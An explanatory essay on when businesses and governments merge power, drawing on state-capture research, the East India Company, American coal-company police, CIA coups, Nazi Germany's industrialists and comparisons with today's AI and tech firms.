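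Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition* reports that in countries with a lot of capture, the firms that paid grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but firms as a whole grew less than half as fast as those in low-capture countries. The firms that paid were also more than five times as likely as other firms to report that their property had become more secure, while the average firm's property was less secure. This is the survey result closest to merged power, because courts and police enforce property rights, so these firms were in effect buying the state's protection privately.

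The firms that paid tended to be new private companies with insecure property rather than dominant firms. The big state-linked firms that survived from communism already had influence and didn't need to pay. Hellman and colleagues conclude that newcomers used capture to compete with these incumbents. Breaking up a monopoly may therefore not end capture if the courts still don't protect smaller firms.

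The survey can't fully separate cause from effect. Hellman and colleagues controlled for differences between countries and firms, but a firm that was about to grow quickly might have had more money for bribes. The survey also covers countries that were rewriting their property laws from scratch, a situation very unlike California's in 2026.

Rich countries have much less open bribery, but Hellman and Kaufmann later argued that capture there often happens legally, through lobbying and campaign finance. Kaufmann analysed a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries and found low levels of capture in Scandinavia and much higher levels in the United States. A definition that includes legal influence fits AI companies better, but it makes capture harder to tell apart from ordinary politics.

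### Elites who share privileges to keep the peace

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast would say that business and government started out merged, and that a few countries later separated them. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), they argue that most societies in history were "natural states", in which several powerful people had armed followers and none could disarm the others. These people kept the peace by dividing up privileges among themselves, such as the sole right to trade in salt. War would have destroyed much of the income from these privileges, so each had a reason not to start one.

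Suppose two armed families each earn 50 from protected trades. A war would destroy 40 of the combined 100, and the winner would take the remaining 60. With even odds, each family can expect 30 from a war, so both prefer peace. If one family acquires better weapons that raise its chance of winning to 90%, it can expect 54 and will fight unless the other gives up part of its share. The weaker family should agree, because it can expect only 6 from fighting. To keep the peace, privileges therefore have to match military strength, so a technology that changes who would win a war also changes who gets the monopolies.

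In what North and his co-authors call an open access order, anyone can start a company or a political party, and the state firmly controls its soldiers. By this standard, it is a warning sign of merger when a large business has to belong to the ruling coalition to operate. If only the president's friends could get permission to build large data centres, a country would be moving back towards a natural state, even if no AI company employed soldiers.

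### Rulers with a stake in prosperity

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a self-interested ruler might still look after the public. Roving bandits take everything and move on, while a stationary bandit settles down and takes a regular share as tax. He wants a good harvest next year, so he leaves people a reason to plant and keeps other bandits away. One of Olson's examples was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whose subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought.

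The larger a ruler's share of the economy, the more he loses when it is damaged. If he collects half of everything the country produces, every $2 of damage costs him $1. He would therefore turn down a $1 million bribe for a law that would cost the country more than $2 million. For a tycoon whose income is 1% of output, a law that brought him $1 million would be worth having until it cost the country $100 million.

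Olson called a large stake like the ruler's an "encompassing interest". The idea fits the slow growth in Hellman and Kaufmann's high-capture countries, and it suggests that capture by a narrow group of firms can do more economic damage than a secure dictator would. But Olson's ruler still sets taxes to suit himself, and if he expects to lose power next year, he has reason to take what he can, like a roving bandit. He also needs his subjects to work, and 80,000 Hours warned that this might no longer be true if AI companies provided most of the revenue.

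### Five questions for judging a case

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any arrangement between a firm and a government. The questions are not an established test, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

1. Who gives the orders? Winters's types differ mainly in who commands the force that protects wealth.
2. Who pays? Private money buys public decisions in state capture, but taxpayers may also fund force that mainly helps a company.
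3. Who profits? Hellman and colleagues look at how firms and officials divide the gains, and Olson at whether the people in charge also lose when the country does.
4. Can either side refuse? Indonesia's rich could abandon Suharto, and he fell when they did.
5. Who can hold them to account? Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, finds that captors often go on to disable courts, auditors and the media. Hellman and Kaufmann found much less capture in countries with stronger civil liberties.

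The questions about orders, refusal and accountability help to show whether power has merged. Those about payment and profit help to show who benefits. As an invented example, suppose a city's police force uses a company's face-recognition system:

| | Ordinary contract | Merged power |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | The police choose whom to look for | The company adds its own critics to the list |
| Payment | The city pays a published price | The city pays a secret price, and the company funds the mayor's campaign |
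| Profit | About what a rival supplier would earn | Much more, and the mayor's family owns shares |
| Refusal | Either side can end the contract | The police can't work without the system, and the company would lose its licence if it left |
| Accountability | Judges and councillors can inspect the records | No outsider can see them |

Real cases will usually be mixed. A company might give no orders but supply software that an army can't replace. That gives it great power over the government, but the two haven't merged as long as the company is willing to use that power to resist. A company that could refuse the government but never does, because it expects favours in return, is more worrying. From outside, it can look the same as a company that agrees with the government.

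### Mergers that serve a ruler or the public

Politicians often lead state capture themselves. Dávid-Barrett cites Hungary under Viktor Orbán and says observers usually assume such leaders want to stay in power or avoid prosecution. Business owners may then be little more than useful allies. In South Africa under Jacob Zuma, the two sides wanted different things. The Gupta family's businesses captured parts of the state, while Zuma helped them partly because earlier scandals had left him needing protection from prosecution. It is harder to tell which side ended up in command in Germany in the 1930s and Russia after 2000.

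A close alliance between government and industry can also serve the public. During the Second World War, the US government ordered carmakers to stop building cars, and they made tanks and bombers instead. As Winters notes in The American Interest, the top income tax rate reached 94% in 1944 and stayed above 90% until 1964. The richest Americans gained little over those decades, while average incomes rose quickly. Government and industry were not fully merged, because a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated wasteful contractors. North, Wallis and Weingast's natural states are closer to a full merger, and even there ordinary people gain something if the alternative is civil war.

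A rich owner and a friendly government are not enough to establish capture. Dávid-Barrett warns against identifying the winners from a policy and assuming they brought it about, since policies often have unintended effects. She wants evidence of what the captors meant to do and how they influenced the decision, such as through payments, appointments or promises of favours.

The size of the benefit also depends on what the owners would have earned otherwise. Suppose an AI company makes $300 million from a surveillance contract, but its engineers could have earned it $200 million on other work. The contract is worth $100 million to shareholders. If a founder owns half the shares, he gains $50 million. If pension funds own nearly all of them, most of the money goes to future pensioners. If the government had threatened to close the company unless it signed, we could infer very little from the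 $100 million about who was in charge.

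## What happened when companies commanded force?

The East India Company, the best-known company with its own army, collected taxes, ran courts and fought wars across much of India. American coal companies later had similar power on a smaller scale, through police who held state commissions but were paid by the companies. In both cases, the force protected the owners' income, and the people it was used against had little say in either the company or the government. It took decades to bring these forces under public control.

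### A trading company with powers of government

On 31 December 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave a company of London merchants the sole right to English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope for 15 years. Anyone who traded there without the company's licence could go to prison and lose ship and cargo, and the Crown and the company would split the proceeds equally. The monopoly depended on state force from the start, and the Crown had a financial interest in enforcing it.

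The English East India Company's early voyages were small and expensive. Investors put up £60,450 for the 1603 voyage, of which £48,140 went on ships and provisions. The ships carried £11,160 in gold and silver but only £1,142 in goods, because Asian merchants wanted little that England made. The company also had to fight. It captured a large Portuguese ship in 1602 and beat a Portuguese fleet off the Indian coast in 1612, but the better-funded Dutch East India Company drove it out of most of the spice trade. In India it traded by permission of the Mughal emperor, who was far stronger.

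Historians disagree about when the East India Company became a government. In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that it was one almost from the start. He calls it a company-state, meaning a company that holds powers of government. By the 1680s it ruled Madras, Bombay and the island of St Helena, where it held courts, raised taxes and kept soldiers. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon.

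In an older account, the East India Company was a trader that became a conqueror in the middle of the 18th century. The politician Edmund Burke said that the company's constitution "began in commerce and ended in empire". The historian William Dalrymple quotes him with approval in *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*, DT Next's reprint of his August 2026 newspaper essay. But Dalrymple also writes that the charter let the company run colonies and wage war from the beginning, which is closer to Stern's view. The company did not get the explicit power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers until a later charter, in 1661.

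Much of this dispute is about scale. A company that holds trials in three small settlements is already governing, as Stern says, but it can't do much harm to an empire. After 1765 the same company governed perhaps 20 to 30 million people.

### The conquest of Bengal

Bengal was one of the richest provinces in India. In 1756 its ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook it and then plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, and with local bankers who wanted a new government. When the armies met at Plassey in June 1757, Mir Jafar's troops stood aside. Clive won, and the company put Mir Jafar on the throne in return for huge payments to itself and its officers.

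A second victory, at Buxar in 1764, left the Mughal emperor with little bargaining power. In August 1765 he granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes in exchange for a fixed yearly payment.

The company took over a working tax system. Landholders collected money from the peasants, kept some for their expenses and passed the rest to the company. The company spent part of it on soldiers and part on Bengali cloth to sell in London, so it needed to send less silver from England. Suppose a village paid £100 in tax and the company used £40 of it to buy the village's cloth. The company got the cloth for nothing and had £60 left for its army. With a larger army, it could conquer more villages and tax them too. This resembles the circle Zingales described between profits and lobbying, except that the company spent its profits on soldiers.

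The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine and smallpox followed. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that at least a million people died, and perhaps as many as 10 million. The higher figure comes from Warren Hastings, the company's governor, who guessed that a third of Bengal's population had died. Some later historians estimate closer to a million, partly because the famine was much worse in some districts than in others.

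Drought started the famine, but the company made it worse by taking money that people needed for food. Mukunda writes that it raised taxes while they starved. Hastings reported in 1772 that Bengal had yielded more net revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and admitted that collectors had used violence to keep revenue up.

Olson's reasoning about stationary bandits implies that the company, as Bengal's only tax collector, should have wanted the people to survive and work. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gives the likely explanation for why it behaved otherwise. Officials in India expected to make a fortune in a few years and go home, and they didn't much care what happened to the country afterwards. Shareholders in London had a longer-term interest, but letters took around six months to reach Calcutta, which made it hard for them to control the officials.

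### How Parliament took control

The company had long been buying influence in London. In 1693 it was using its own shares to bribe ministers and members of Parliament, and Dalrymple calls the parliamentary inquiry that followed the world's first corporate lobbying scandal. After that, the company preferred to support friendly candidates.

Estimates of the company's strength in Parliament differ. Dalrymple says that about 40% of MPs (about 220 of 558) were shareholders. Mukunda says that in the 1770s almost one in four (about 140) owned shares in the company or was on its payroll. Dalrymple also says that one in 20 MPs (about 28) sat on the company's board. The board had only 24 seats, so he is presumably counting over many years, and the same may be true of his 40%.

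The government had its own reasons to protect the company, which from 1767 paid it £400,000 a year out of the revenues of Bengal. But army costs rose, the famine damaged the Bengal economy, and a banking crisis in 1772 cut off credit. The company could no longer pay its debts, and in 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million. The government also let the company ship tea directly to the American colonies on favourable terms, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

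In return for the loan, Parliament demanded some control. It gained the rest over the next 85 years:

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act created a governor-general and council in Calcutta and a royal court there, and capped the company's dividend until it repaid the loan |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act gave a government Board of Control authority over political and military decisions, and left trade to the company |
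| 1793 | Parliament renewed the company's monopoly and its rule in India for 20 years |
| 1813 | The company lost its monopoly of trade with India, but kept the China trade |
| 1833 | The company had to give up trade altogether and governed India on behalf of the Crown |
| 1858 | The Crown took over the company's territory and army |

The company's monopoly depended on a charter that the state could refuse to renew, so Mukunda's description of the company as "answerable only to its shareholders" was never entirely true, and after 1784 it was plainly false.

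Regulation did not stop the conquests, and the company gained most of its territory after 1784. Dalrymple puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, while Mukunda puts it at some 260,000 without giving a date. Both say it was about twice the size of the British Army. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, took large parts of India while the company's directors complained about the expense. Parliament had changed who could give orders in London, but those orders took several months to reach the governor-general in Calcutta, who still had an army.

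Parliament also failed to punish anyone important. Burke led the impeachment of Hastings, whose trial opened in February 1788 and ended in acquittal seven years later.

The company lost India after a rebellion in 1857 that began among its own Indian soldiers. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, Dalrymple concludes from this history that "states can master corporations". Britain mastered the company only after the company had ruled Bengal for almost a century. For most of that time, ministers slowly turned it into a branch of government rather than taking its powers away.

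The transfer of rule from the East India Company to the British government did not give Indians control either. They had no vote in Parliament, and they had had none at the company's shareholder meetings. Parliament did, however, protect the shareholders. When it ended the company's trade in 1833, it guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes. They received it until 1874, 16 years after the company stopped governing.

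One of the five questions for judging whether power has merged is who gives the orders, and the answer was different in 1765, 1803 and 1857. The answers about payment and profit hardly changed. Indian taxpayers paid for the army throughout, and investors and officials in Britain received much of the benefit.

### Pennsylvania's company police

In some valleys, American coal companies had most of the powers that mattered to residents, though they never ruled provinces. A miner often rented his house from the company that employed him and bought his food in its store. If he went on strike, the company could dismiss him and evict his family. To evict families who resisted, it needed people who could lawfully use force.

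Pennsylvania had no state police force until 1905, and each county relied on an elected sheriff. In 1865 the legislature let railroads employ police officers, and it soon gave mines and ironworks the same right. A company put forward names, and the governor issued commissions for a dollar each. These officers, known as the Coal and Iron Police, had the same power of arrest as constables, but the company paid their wages and they could lose their jobs if they displeased the mine owner.

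On Weber's account this use of force was lawful, but the state had in effect sold the power of arrest to one side in a labour dispute, and it kept very little control over the force it had permitted.

Pennsylvania set up a public police force in 1905, after a long coal strike. But when 15,000 miners struck at 65 mines in Westmoreland County in 1910, the new state police and the sheriff's deputies sided with the employers, along with the Coal and Iron Police. Sixteen people died, nearly all of them strikers or their relatives, and the union lost.

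In February 1929, company police employed by the Pittsburgh Coal Company beat a miner named John Barcoski to death. A jury acquitted the accused of first-degree murder, which caused a public outcry. In 1931 the state let the last company police commissions expire, ending the system after 66 years.

### Ludlow and the Colorado militia

In Colorado, companies paid for part of the state's military force. About 10,000 coal miners went on strike there in September 1913, mostly against the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled. The companies evicted the strikers, and the union put up tents for their families. The companies also brought in armed men from the Baldwin–Felts Detective Agency, a private firm that specialised in breaking strikes. After several shootings, the governor sent in the National Guard, Colorado's militia.

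At first some strikers welcomed the Guard because they expected it to restrain the company's men. But the state could not afford to keep so many troops in the field. By the spring of 1914 most of the ordinary guardsmen had gone home, and the coal companies were paying for a smaller force made up largely of their own guards in militia uniforms.

On 20 April 1914 this force fought the strikers at Ludlow, the largest of the tent camps, and the tents burned. About 20 people died, including two women and 11 children who suffocated in a pit under a tent, where they were hiding from the bullets. Armed miners then attacked mines and guards for ten days until President Wilson sent federal troops, who disarmed both sides. The union gave up the strike in December, and courts-martial acquitted the militiamen.

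Ludlow is a better example of merged power than Pennsylvania's company police. Miners in Pennsylvania could at least tell a company policeman from a soldier, but in Colorado the same man might be a company guard in March and a soldier in April, so complaining to the state about him was of little use. The merger happened because the state ran short of money and the companies offered to pay, not because of any grand plan.

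Local officials sometimes resisted. In 1920, Sid Hatfield, the police chief of Matewan, West Virginia, confronted Baldwin–Felts agents who had been evicting miners. The shoot-out killed ten people, seven of them agents. The next year, agents shot Hatfield dead on the steps of a courthouse. His resistance shows that a company town could still have an independent policeman, although the law did not protect him.

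### The La Follette inquiry

In 1936 the US Senate set up a committee under Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin to investigate how employers interfered with unions. Over the next five years it documented employers' spies, strikebreakers, private police and stores of weapons. In Harlan County, Kentucky, it found that coal companies paid most of the sheriff's deputies.

The committee also obtained a newsreel that its makers had withheld from cinemas. It showed Chicago police attacking a crowd near a Republic Steel plant on 30 May 1937. The police killed ten people. Although the city paid these officers, the inquiry found that the steel company had given them weapons and let them use its plant as a base.

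Publicity helped to end the practice, but a change in the law probably mattered more. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it illegal for employers to coerce workers over joining a union, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. Employers that had to bargain with unions had less use for private armies. Baldwin–Felts closed in 1937. Congress never passed the committee's bill against private arsenals and strikebreakers, so employers could still hire armed guards, but they mostly stopped using them against unions.

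### Share prices and secret coups

Companies can also gain from force that they neither command nor pay for. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) measured such gains by tracking the share prices of companies whose property foreign governments had seized. If the US government then secretly decided to overthrow the government responsible, the company stood to get its property back. Because the decision was secret, the share price should not have reacted to it unless someone had leaked it.

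The study covers every coup attempt by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for which the planning documents were public and the target had seized property from a company listed on a stock exchange. That left five countries. The economists used the documents to date 22 secret events, mostly approvals by a head of government or intelligence agency, or grants of at least $1 million. They counted cancellations as bad news for the company.

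They then calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the wider market doesn't explain. If a share is expected to rise 1% based on the market but rises 3%, its abnormal return is 2%. Companies had lost very different amounts, so the main estimates are for a hypothetical company that had lost everything it owned.

| Target | Secret events | Abnormal return over four days, for a fully nationalised company |
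|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | 3 | 7.4% |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | 4 | 16.5% |
| Congo, 1960–61 | 5 | 22.7% |
| Cuba, 1960–62 | 6 | −1.4% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Chile, 1970–73 | 4 | 1.7% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Average of the five | | 9.4% |

The average gain rose to 13.4% over 16 days, which is consistent with the information spreading slowly. Real companies gained much less because they had lost only part of their assets. The average company had lost property worth 17.9% of its market value, which implies a gain of about 1.6%. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP, gained about 2.3% from each authorisation against Iran's government.

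With so few events, a few lucky days could produce a false result. Dube and colleagues checked this by comparing the return at each event with the same companies' ordinary returns in an earlier period. In 18 of the 22 cases the return was above the usual median, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 tries. They also moved all the dates forwards or backwards by up to 40 days and found no effect on the false dates. Similar companies that had lost no property didn't gain.

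Newspaper coverage of the same crises does not seem to explain the effect. When the economists dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, the average effect rose to 12.5%. Coups that the CIA approved and later called off are stronger evidence of a leak. Companies still gained when the CIA approved these coups, and a fully nationalised company lost 11.7% in the four days after a cancellation.

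The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The average is 9.4% across all five countries but about 6% without Congo, which is represented by only one company, the Belgian mining firm Union Minière. Cuba may show no effect because everyone already expected an invasion, or because traders expected it to fail.

Most of the share-price gain came before the coups. In Iran, a fully nationalised company gained about 13.6% over the 13 days following each of three secret authorisations, which compounds to 46.6%. The first day of the new government added another 7%. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, the authorisations accounted for between 55% and 87% of the total gain.

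The results show that somebody with secret information was trading or talking to people who were, and that companies had a good reason to want the coups. They don't show that the companies caused the coups, and Dube and colleagues say they can't tell whether economic interests decided American policy.

Separate evidence points to close contact between companies and the CIA. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, was by one account a former director of the United Fruit Company, whose land the Guatemalan government had taken. A CIA officer who helped overthrow Iran's government later wrote that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had proposed the first plan for it. The American telephone company ITT, which had $107 million of property at stake in Chile, offered the CIA $1 million to get rid of the country's president, Salvador Allende.

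But American officials had a Cold War motive that can explain the same decisions. The study's own list of operations includes coup plans in Albania and Tibet, where no multinational had lost property. The US Justice Department also sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade days after the Guatemalan coup, which a company in control of American policy would hardly have allowed. In Iran, too, Anglo-Iranian kept only 40% of the business it had once had to itself, and American companies got another 40%.

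Most likely, the companies influenced which governments Washington saw as dangerous, then profited from a policy that also had other causes. That falls short of merged power, because the government could still act against the companies. But the public could not judge this at the time, because the operations were secret and the United States did not seriously investigate them until the mid-1970s.

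### Are AI firms like the East India Company?

Dalrymple and Mukunda both use the East India Company as a warning about today's technology firms, though neither claims that the two are the same. Dalrymple notes that tech companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, and Mukunda accepts that no company has yet monopolised AI. Both argue that economic power is turning into political and military power again, and that governments should act sooner this time.

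Some of Dalrymple's comparisons are weak. He notes that Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion is roughly Germany's annual output. But a market value is what investors think all of a company's future profits are worth, while annual output is what a country produces in a year. Nvidia's sales were running at about $460 billion a year in late 2026. Chip shares also fell about 40% in a few months, and Germany's output couldn't fall that far that fast without a catastrophe.

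It is fairer to compare company spending with government spending. Dalrymple says the East India Company spent about £8.5 million a year in Britain at the end of the 18th century, a quarter of what the British government spent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, roughly a tenth of what the US federal government spends. By this measure, the four companies together matter less to the US than the East India Company did to Britain, though a tenth is still a large share.

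The biggest tech firms seek political influence, as the East India Company did, but they have less of it. Dalrymple reports that they spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Those lobbyists still have to persuade legislators, whereas MPs who owned East India stock voted on matters that affected their own dividends.

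The comparison between the East India Company and AI firms fails on taxation. The company could keep an army of 200,000 because it taxed people who could not refuse. An AI firm must get its money from customers, investors or governments, and most customers can leave. It also has no courts of its own and no legal monopoly like the one Elizabeth granted the company. It operates a few hours' flight from Washington, while Wellesley was months by sea from his superiors.

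*The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that companies no longer need territory to govern people. They can do so by controlling the infrastructure and data people depend on, because users can neither leave nor influence the companies' decisions. As an example, it says Anthropic's proposed public fund, which would hold the company's shares, would pay the public without giving it a say.

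The article is right that money and votes are different things. The East India Company, for example, gave votes to its investors but not to Bengal's taxpayers. But the claim that people can't leave is too strong for most AI products. It is much more accurate for a few kinds of infrastructure, of which satellite networks are the best example.

SpaceX, xAI's owner, also runs the satellite internet service Starlink. According to Dalrymple, Starlink has over 10,000 satellites, almost two-thirds of all working spacecraft in orbit. Ukraine's army has depended on it since 2022 for communications, drones and aiming artillery. *Too Big to Nationalize*, by Notes from the Circus, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the military version of the service began cutting off any drone flying faster than about 100 miles an hour on 14 October 2026. One Ukrainian commander said his drones now had to fly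 slower and the Russians were shooting down more of them. Tewari's *Will Tech Oligarchies Be The Death Of The Nation-state?* reports that another commander told the *New York Times* the limit had cost his unit more than $1 million and delayed missions by three days.

It is unclear who made the decision. The *Journal* reported that Elon Musk imposed the limit himself after discussing Ukraine with President Trump, and that officials disagreed about whether he had consulted the administration first. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Washington had not cut Ukraine off and pointed to Starlink's terms of service. If Musk acted alone, a private owner changed the course of some battles in a foreign war. If he acted for the administration, the government used a company to do something it preferred not to do openly, which would be closer to a merging of corporate and state power. Ukrainians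 could not tell which had happened.

Either way, SpaceX had this power because its service was hard to replace, and it needed no soldiers of its own. An AI company could gain similar power if an army relied on its model to choose targets or defend networks and couldn't quickly switch to a rival's. How far the comparison applies therefore depends heavily on whether AI markets end up concentrated. Mukunda warns that competition would not remove the danger, because rival firms would fight one another for political power. They might, but any one of them would find it much harder to threaten a government that can choose between suppliers.

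Dalrymple also mentions that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, according to Common Dreams. He sees this as putting executives directly into positions of federal power. The arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest if the executives can influence what the army buys. But its chain of command is almost the reverse of the East India Company's. Mukunda notes that the company's soldiers swore their oath to the company and not to the Crown, whereas the new officers swear theirs to the US Constitution and have to obey superiors who don't work for their firms.

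The American coalfields are a closer match for AI firms than Bengal is. A coal company could get its way by force without an empire, as long as the state was short of money or manpower and willing to let a private firm fill the gap. A police department that can't afford its own analysts, and accepts free or cheap AI surveillance from a company with interests in the area, would be in a similar position to Colorado in 1914. Whether the company could influence whom the police watched would depend on the terms of the deal and on who could inspect them.

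## When big firms and an authoritarian ruler join forces, who ends up in command?

In Germany after 1933 and Russia after 2000, the ruler ended up in command. Some of the businessmen who lost power to him had helped him into office, and others had backed his predecessor. Most of them gained at first and many stayed rich, but they could no longer refuse him. In China, the Communist Party already controlled the police, the courts and the main banks when it began disciplining Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, in 2020. In each country, the outcome depended on which side needed the other more.

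### Big business and Hitler's rise

On 20 February 1933, three weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, a group of industrialists and bankers met him at the Berlin residence of his minister Hermann Göring. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy, then left. Göring asked them to pay for the election due on 5 March, and said it would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. They set up a fund of three million Reichsmarks.

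In *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), the American historian Henry Turner rejected many historians' long-held assumption that big business had also paid for Hitler's rise before 1933. He argued that only a handful of prominent businessmen had given the Nazis substantial sums, that firms spread their money among several right-wing parties as a hedge, and that the Nazi Party largely financed itself. He also thought business leaders had played almost no part in the negotiations that made Hitler chancellor. The February meeting doesn't refute any of this, because Hitler was already in office.

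In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth asked how much a connection to the Nazis was worth once they had power. They counted a businessman as connected if he had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had supported Hitler politically at a crucial moment, for example by signing a petition asking the president to appoint Hitler chancellor. This group included donors from the February meeting. They then used a 1932 handbook of company boards to identify connected firms, which were those that any of these men managed or served on the supervisory board, the body that hired and fired managers.

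By this definition 115 of the 751 firms in their data, or about one in seven, were connected:

| | Connected firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average market value, December 1932 | 42.3 million Reichsmarks | 8.4 million Reichsmarks |
| Share of total market value | 56% | 44% |
| Average share return, November 1932 to January 1933 | about 12% | about 10% |
| Average share return, January to March 1933 | about 7% | about 0% |

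The gap in early 1933 grew to 8.4 percentage points when Ferguson and Voth allowed for differences in size and dividends. It was still 6.5 points when they left out firms whose only connection was the February meeting. Connected shares had also done unusually well in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis won their biggest vote so far and seemed close to office. Those shares fell back once Hitler's talks with the president failed.

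The 56% figure can overstate how widely business supported Hitler. Leading German businessmen often sat on several boards, so one Nazi supporter could make several companies "connected" even if everyone else on those boards disliked Hitler. Share prices measure only what investors expected. The German market as a whole rose 12% between mid-January and June 1933, about as much as London's and Paris's. Investors expected Hitler to be good for connected firms, but they don't seem to have expected him to be especially good for business in general.

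Knox (2026) argues in *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again* that monopolies fuel fascism, and that Americans learned this from Nazi Germany and then forgot it. He points out that cartels also worked for Francisco Franco's regime in Spain. The size of the connected firms partly supports his argument, since large companies have more reason than small ones to pay for political change.

But Turner's evidence counts against Knox's claim if Knox means that monopolies put Hitler in power. Britain also had powerful cartels in the 1930s, some of them encouraged by the government, and it stayed a democracy. Concentration more plausibly helped Hitler after he took office. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, describes how the regime sorted industry into 13 groups and encouraged firms to join cartels because this made them easier to regulate. A government can control the steel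 supply much more easily by threatening the heads of a few large companies than by dealing with 500 foundries.

### Private shares under public control

The Nazis also rewarded business by selling it state property. The German government had taken over much of the banking system after a crash in 1931, and had bought a controlling interest in United Steelworks, the country's second-largest company, in 1932. Bel's *Against the mainstream* traces how the Nazi government sold its shares in United Steelworks, three big banks and several shipping companies between 1934 and 1938. The sales raised at least 596 million Reichsmarks, or 1.4% of the government's fiscal revenue in those years. No other Western capitalist country had such a policy at the time, and the Nazi Party's own programme had called for nationalising the trusts.

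Bel attributes the Nazi government's sales of state-owned holdings mainly to a need for money and political support. Rearmament had raised public spending to 16.7 billion Reichsmarks in 1935/36, against revenue of 9.7 billion. The sales also pleased industrialists, most of whom had been reluctant to support the party before it took power. The clearest reward went to Fritz Thyssen, one of only two big industrialists who had backed the Nazis early. A reorganisation of United Steelworks cut the state's holding from 52% to below 25%, which left Thyssen in the leading position.

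The government gave up very little control in return. A 1934 law already let it supervise private banks closely, so when it sold its shares in Deutsche Bank, investors took on the dividends and the risk while the state kept much of its control over the bank's lending. Bel also counts the transfer of welfare services to Nazi organisations as privatisation. That stretches the word, since the Nazi party also ran the government and many of the "voluntary" contributions that paid for the services were in practice compulsory.

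Thyssen opposed the war in 1939 and fled abroad, and the state confiscated his property. He had put his name to a book called *I Paid Hitler* by the time French police arrested him the next year and handed him over to Germany, where he spent the rest of the war in captivity.

### Could a German company say no?

Historians still disagree about how free German companies were after 1933. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that private property was much more than a formality, because firms had ample room to plan their own production and investment despite rationing and licences. Even for war projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms a choice of contract types, partly because Nazi leaders thought private owners had better incentives to be efficient.

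Temin thinks these contracts were deeply unequal, because the regime treated ownership as conditional on how the property was used. In 1933 and 1934 it forced Hugo Junkers to give up his aircraft company after he refused to cooperate. The standard form for allocating steel carried a warning that obtaining materials for uses outside the government's plan was economic sabotage, punishable by imprisonment in a concentration camp or death. When an executive of the chemical giant IG Farben allegedly said in 1939 that Hitler and Göring lacked the expertise to judge a technical matter, someone denounced him to the Gestapo, the secret police. After a long interrogation, he had to seek permission to apologise to the local party leader.

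The results also suggest that the state was in command. Consumption made up 69% of German output in 1928 but only 15% of the growth in output over the next nine years. Half of the growth went to government services, including the military. Businessmen helped staff the planning offices, but Temin finds that they didn't choose the goals.

In his 2008 lecture *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, Hayes attacks Buchheim and Scherner more directly. He accepts that the regime preferred to offer firms profits rather than threaten them, but argues that a few spectacular threats frightened everyone else. In 1937 Göring took over iron ore fields from the steel companies for a new state enterprise, the Hermann Göring Works. When the companies resisted, he threatened to prosecute their leaders under economic sabotage laws, and they gave in.

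In October 1938, several heads of German heavy industry met after Göring demanded that industry earn another billion Reichsmarks from exports within a year. He had threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors. A memorandum of the meeting, probably by the chairman of United Steelworks, warned that business "never has been in such danger as today." This is strong evidence because the men were speaking in private, years before the postwar trials gave them reason to claim that the Nazis had forced them to cooperate.

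Buchheim and Scherner note that the Nazi regime rarely carried out its threats against companies after 1938. Hayes replies that it no longer needed to. The rarity of punishment can't settle the disagreement, because companies could have been obeying the threats or ignoring them without consequence.

The freedom to sign a contract is also weak evidence of bargaining power. Suppose a chemical company can earn 8 million marks a year from consumer goods or 10 million from synthetic rubber. It will sign a rubber contract. If the government then withholds building materials for consumer factories, the company's income from consumer goods might fall to 3 million, and it would accept a rubber contract for anything above that. The company signs voluntarily both times, but in the second case the government has decided what its alternatives are.

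The chemical firm Degussa could use its own money only for projects that the government considered useful. In early 1939 it asked for permits and materials to build two factories for its main products, metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide. The responsible official, a former IG Farben employee, refused for three years. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben as a result.

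The state also gained influence inside companies. In 1938–39 the chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa both tried to cut investment because the companies were running short of cash. Hayes shows that they failed partly because some of their own division heads wanted to expand and had the backing of ministries or the military.

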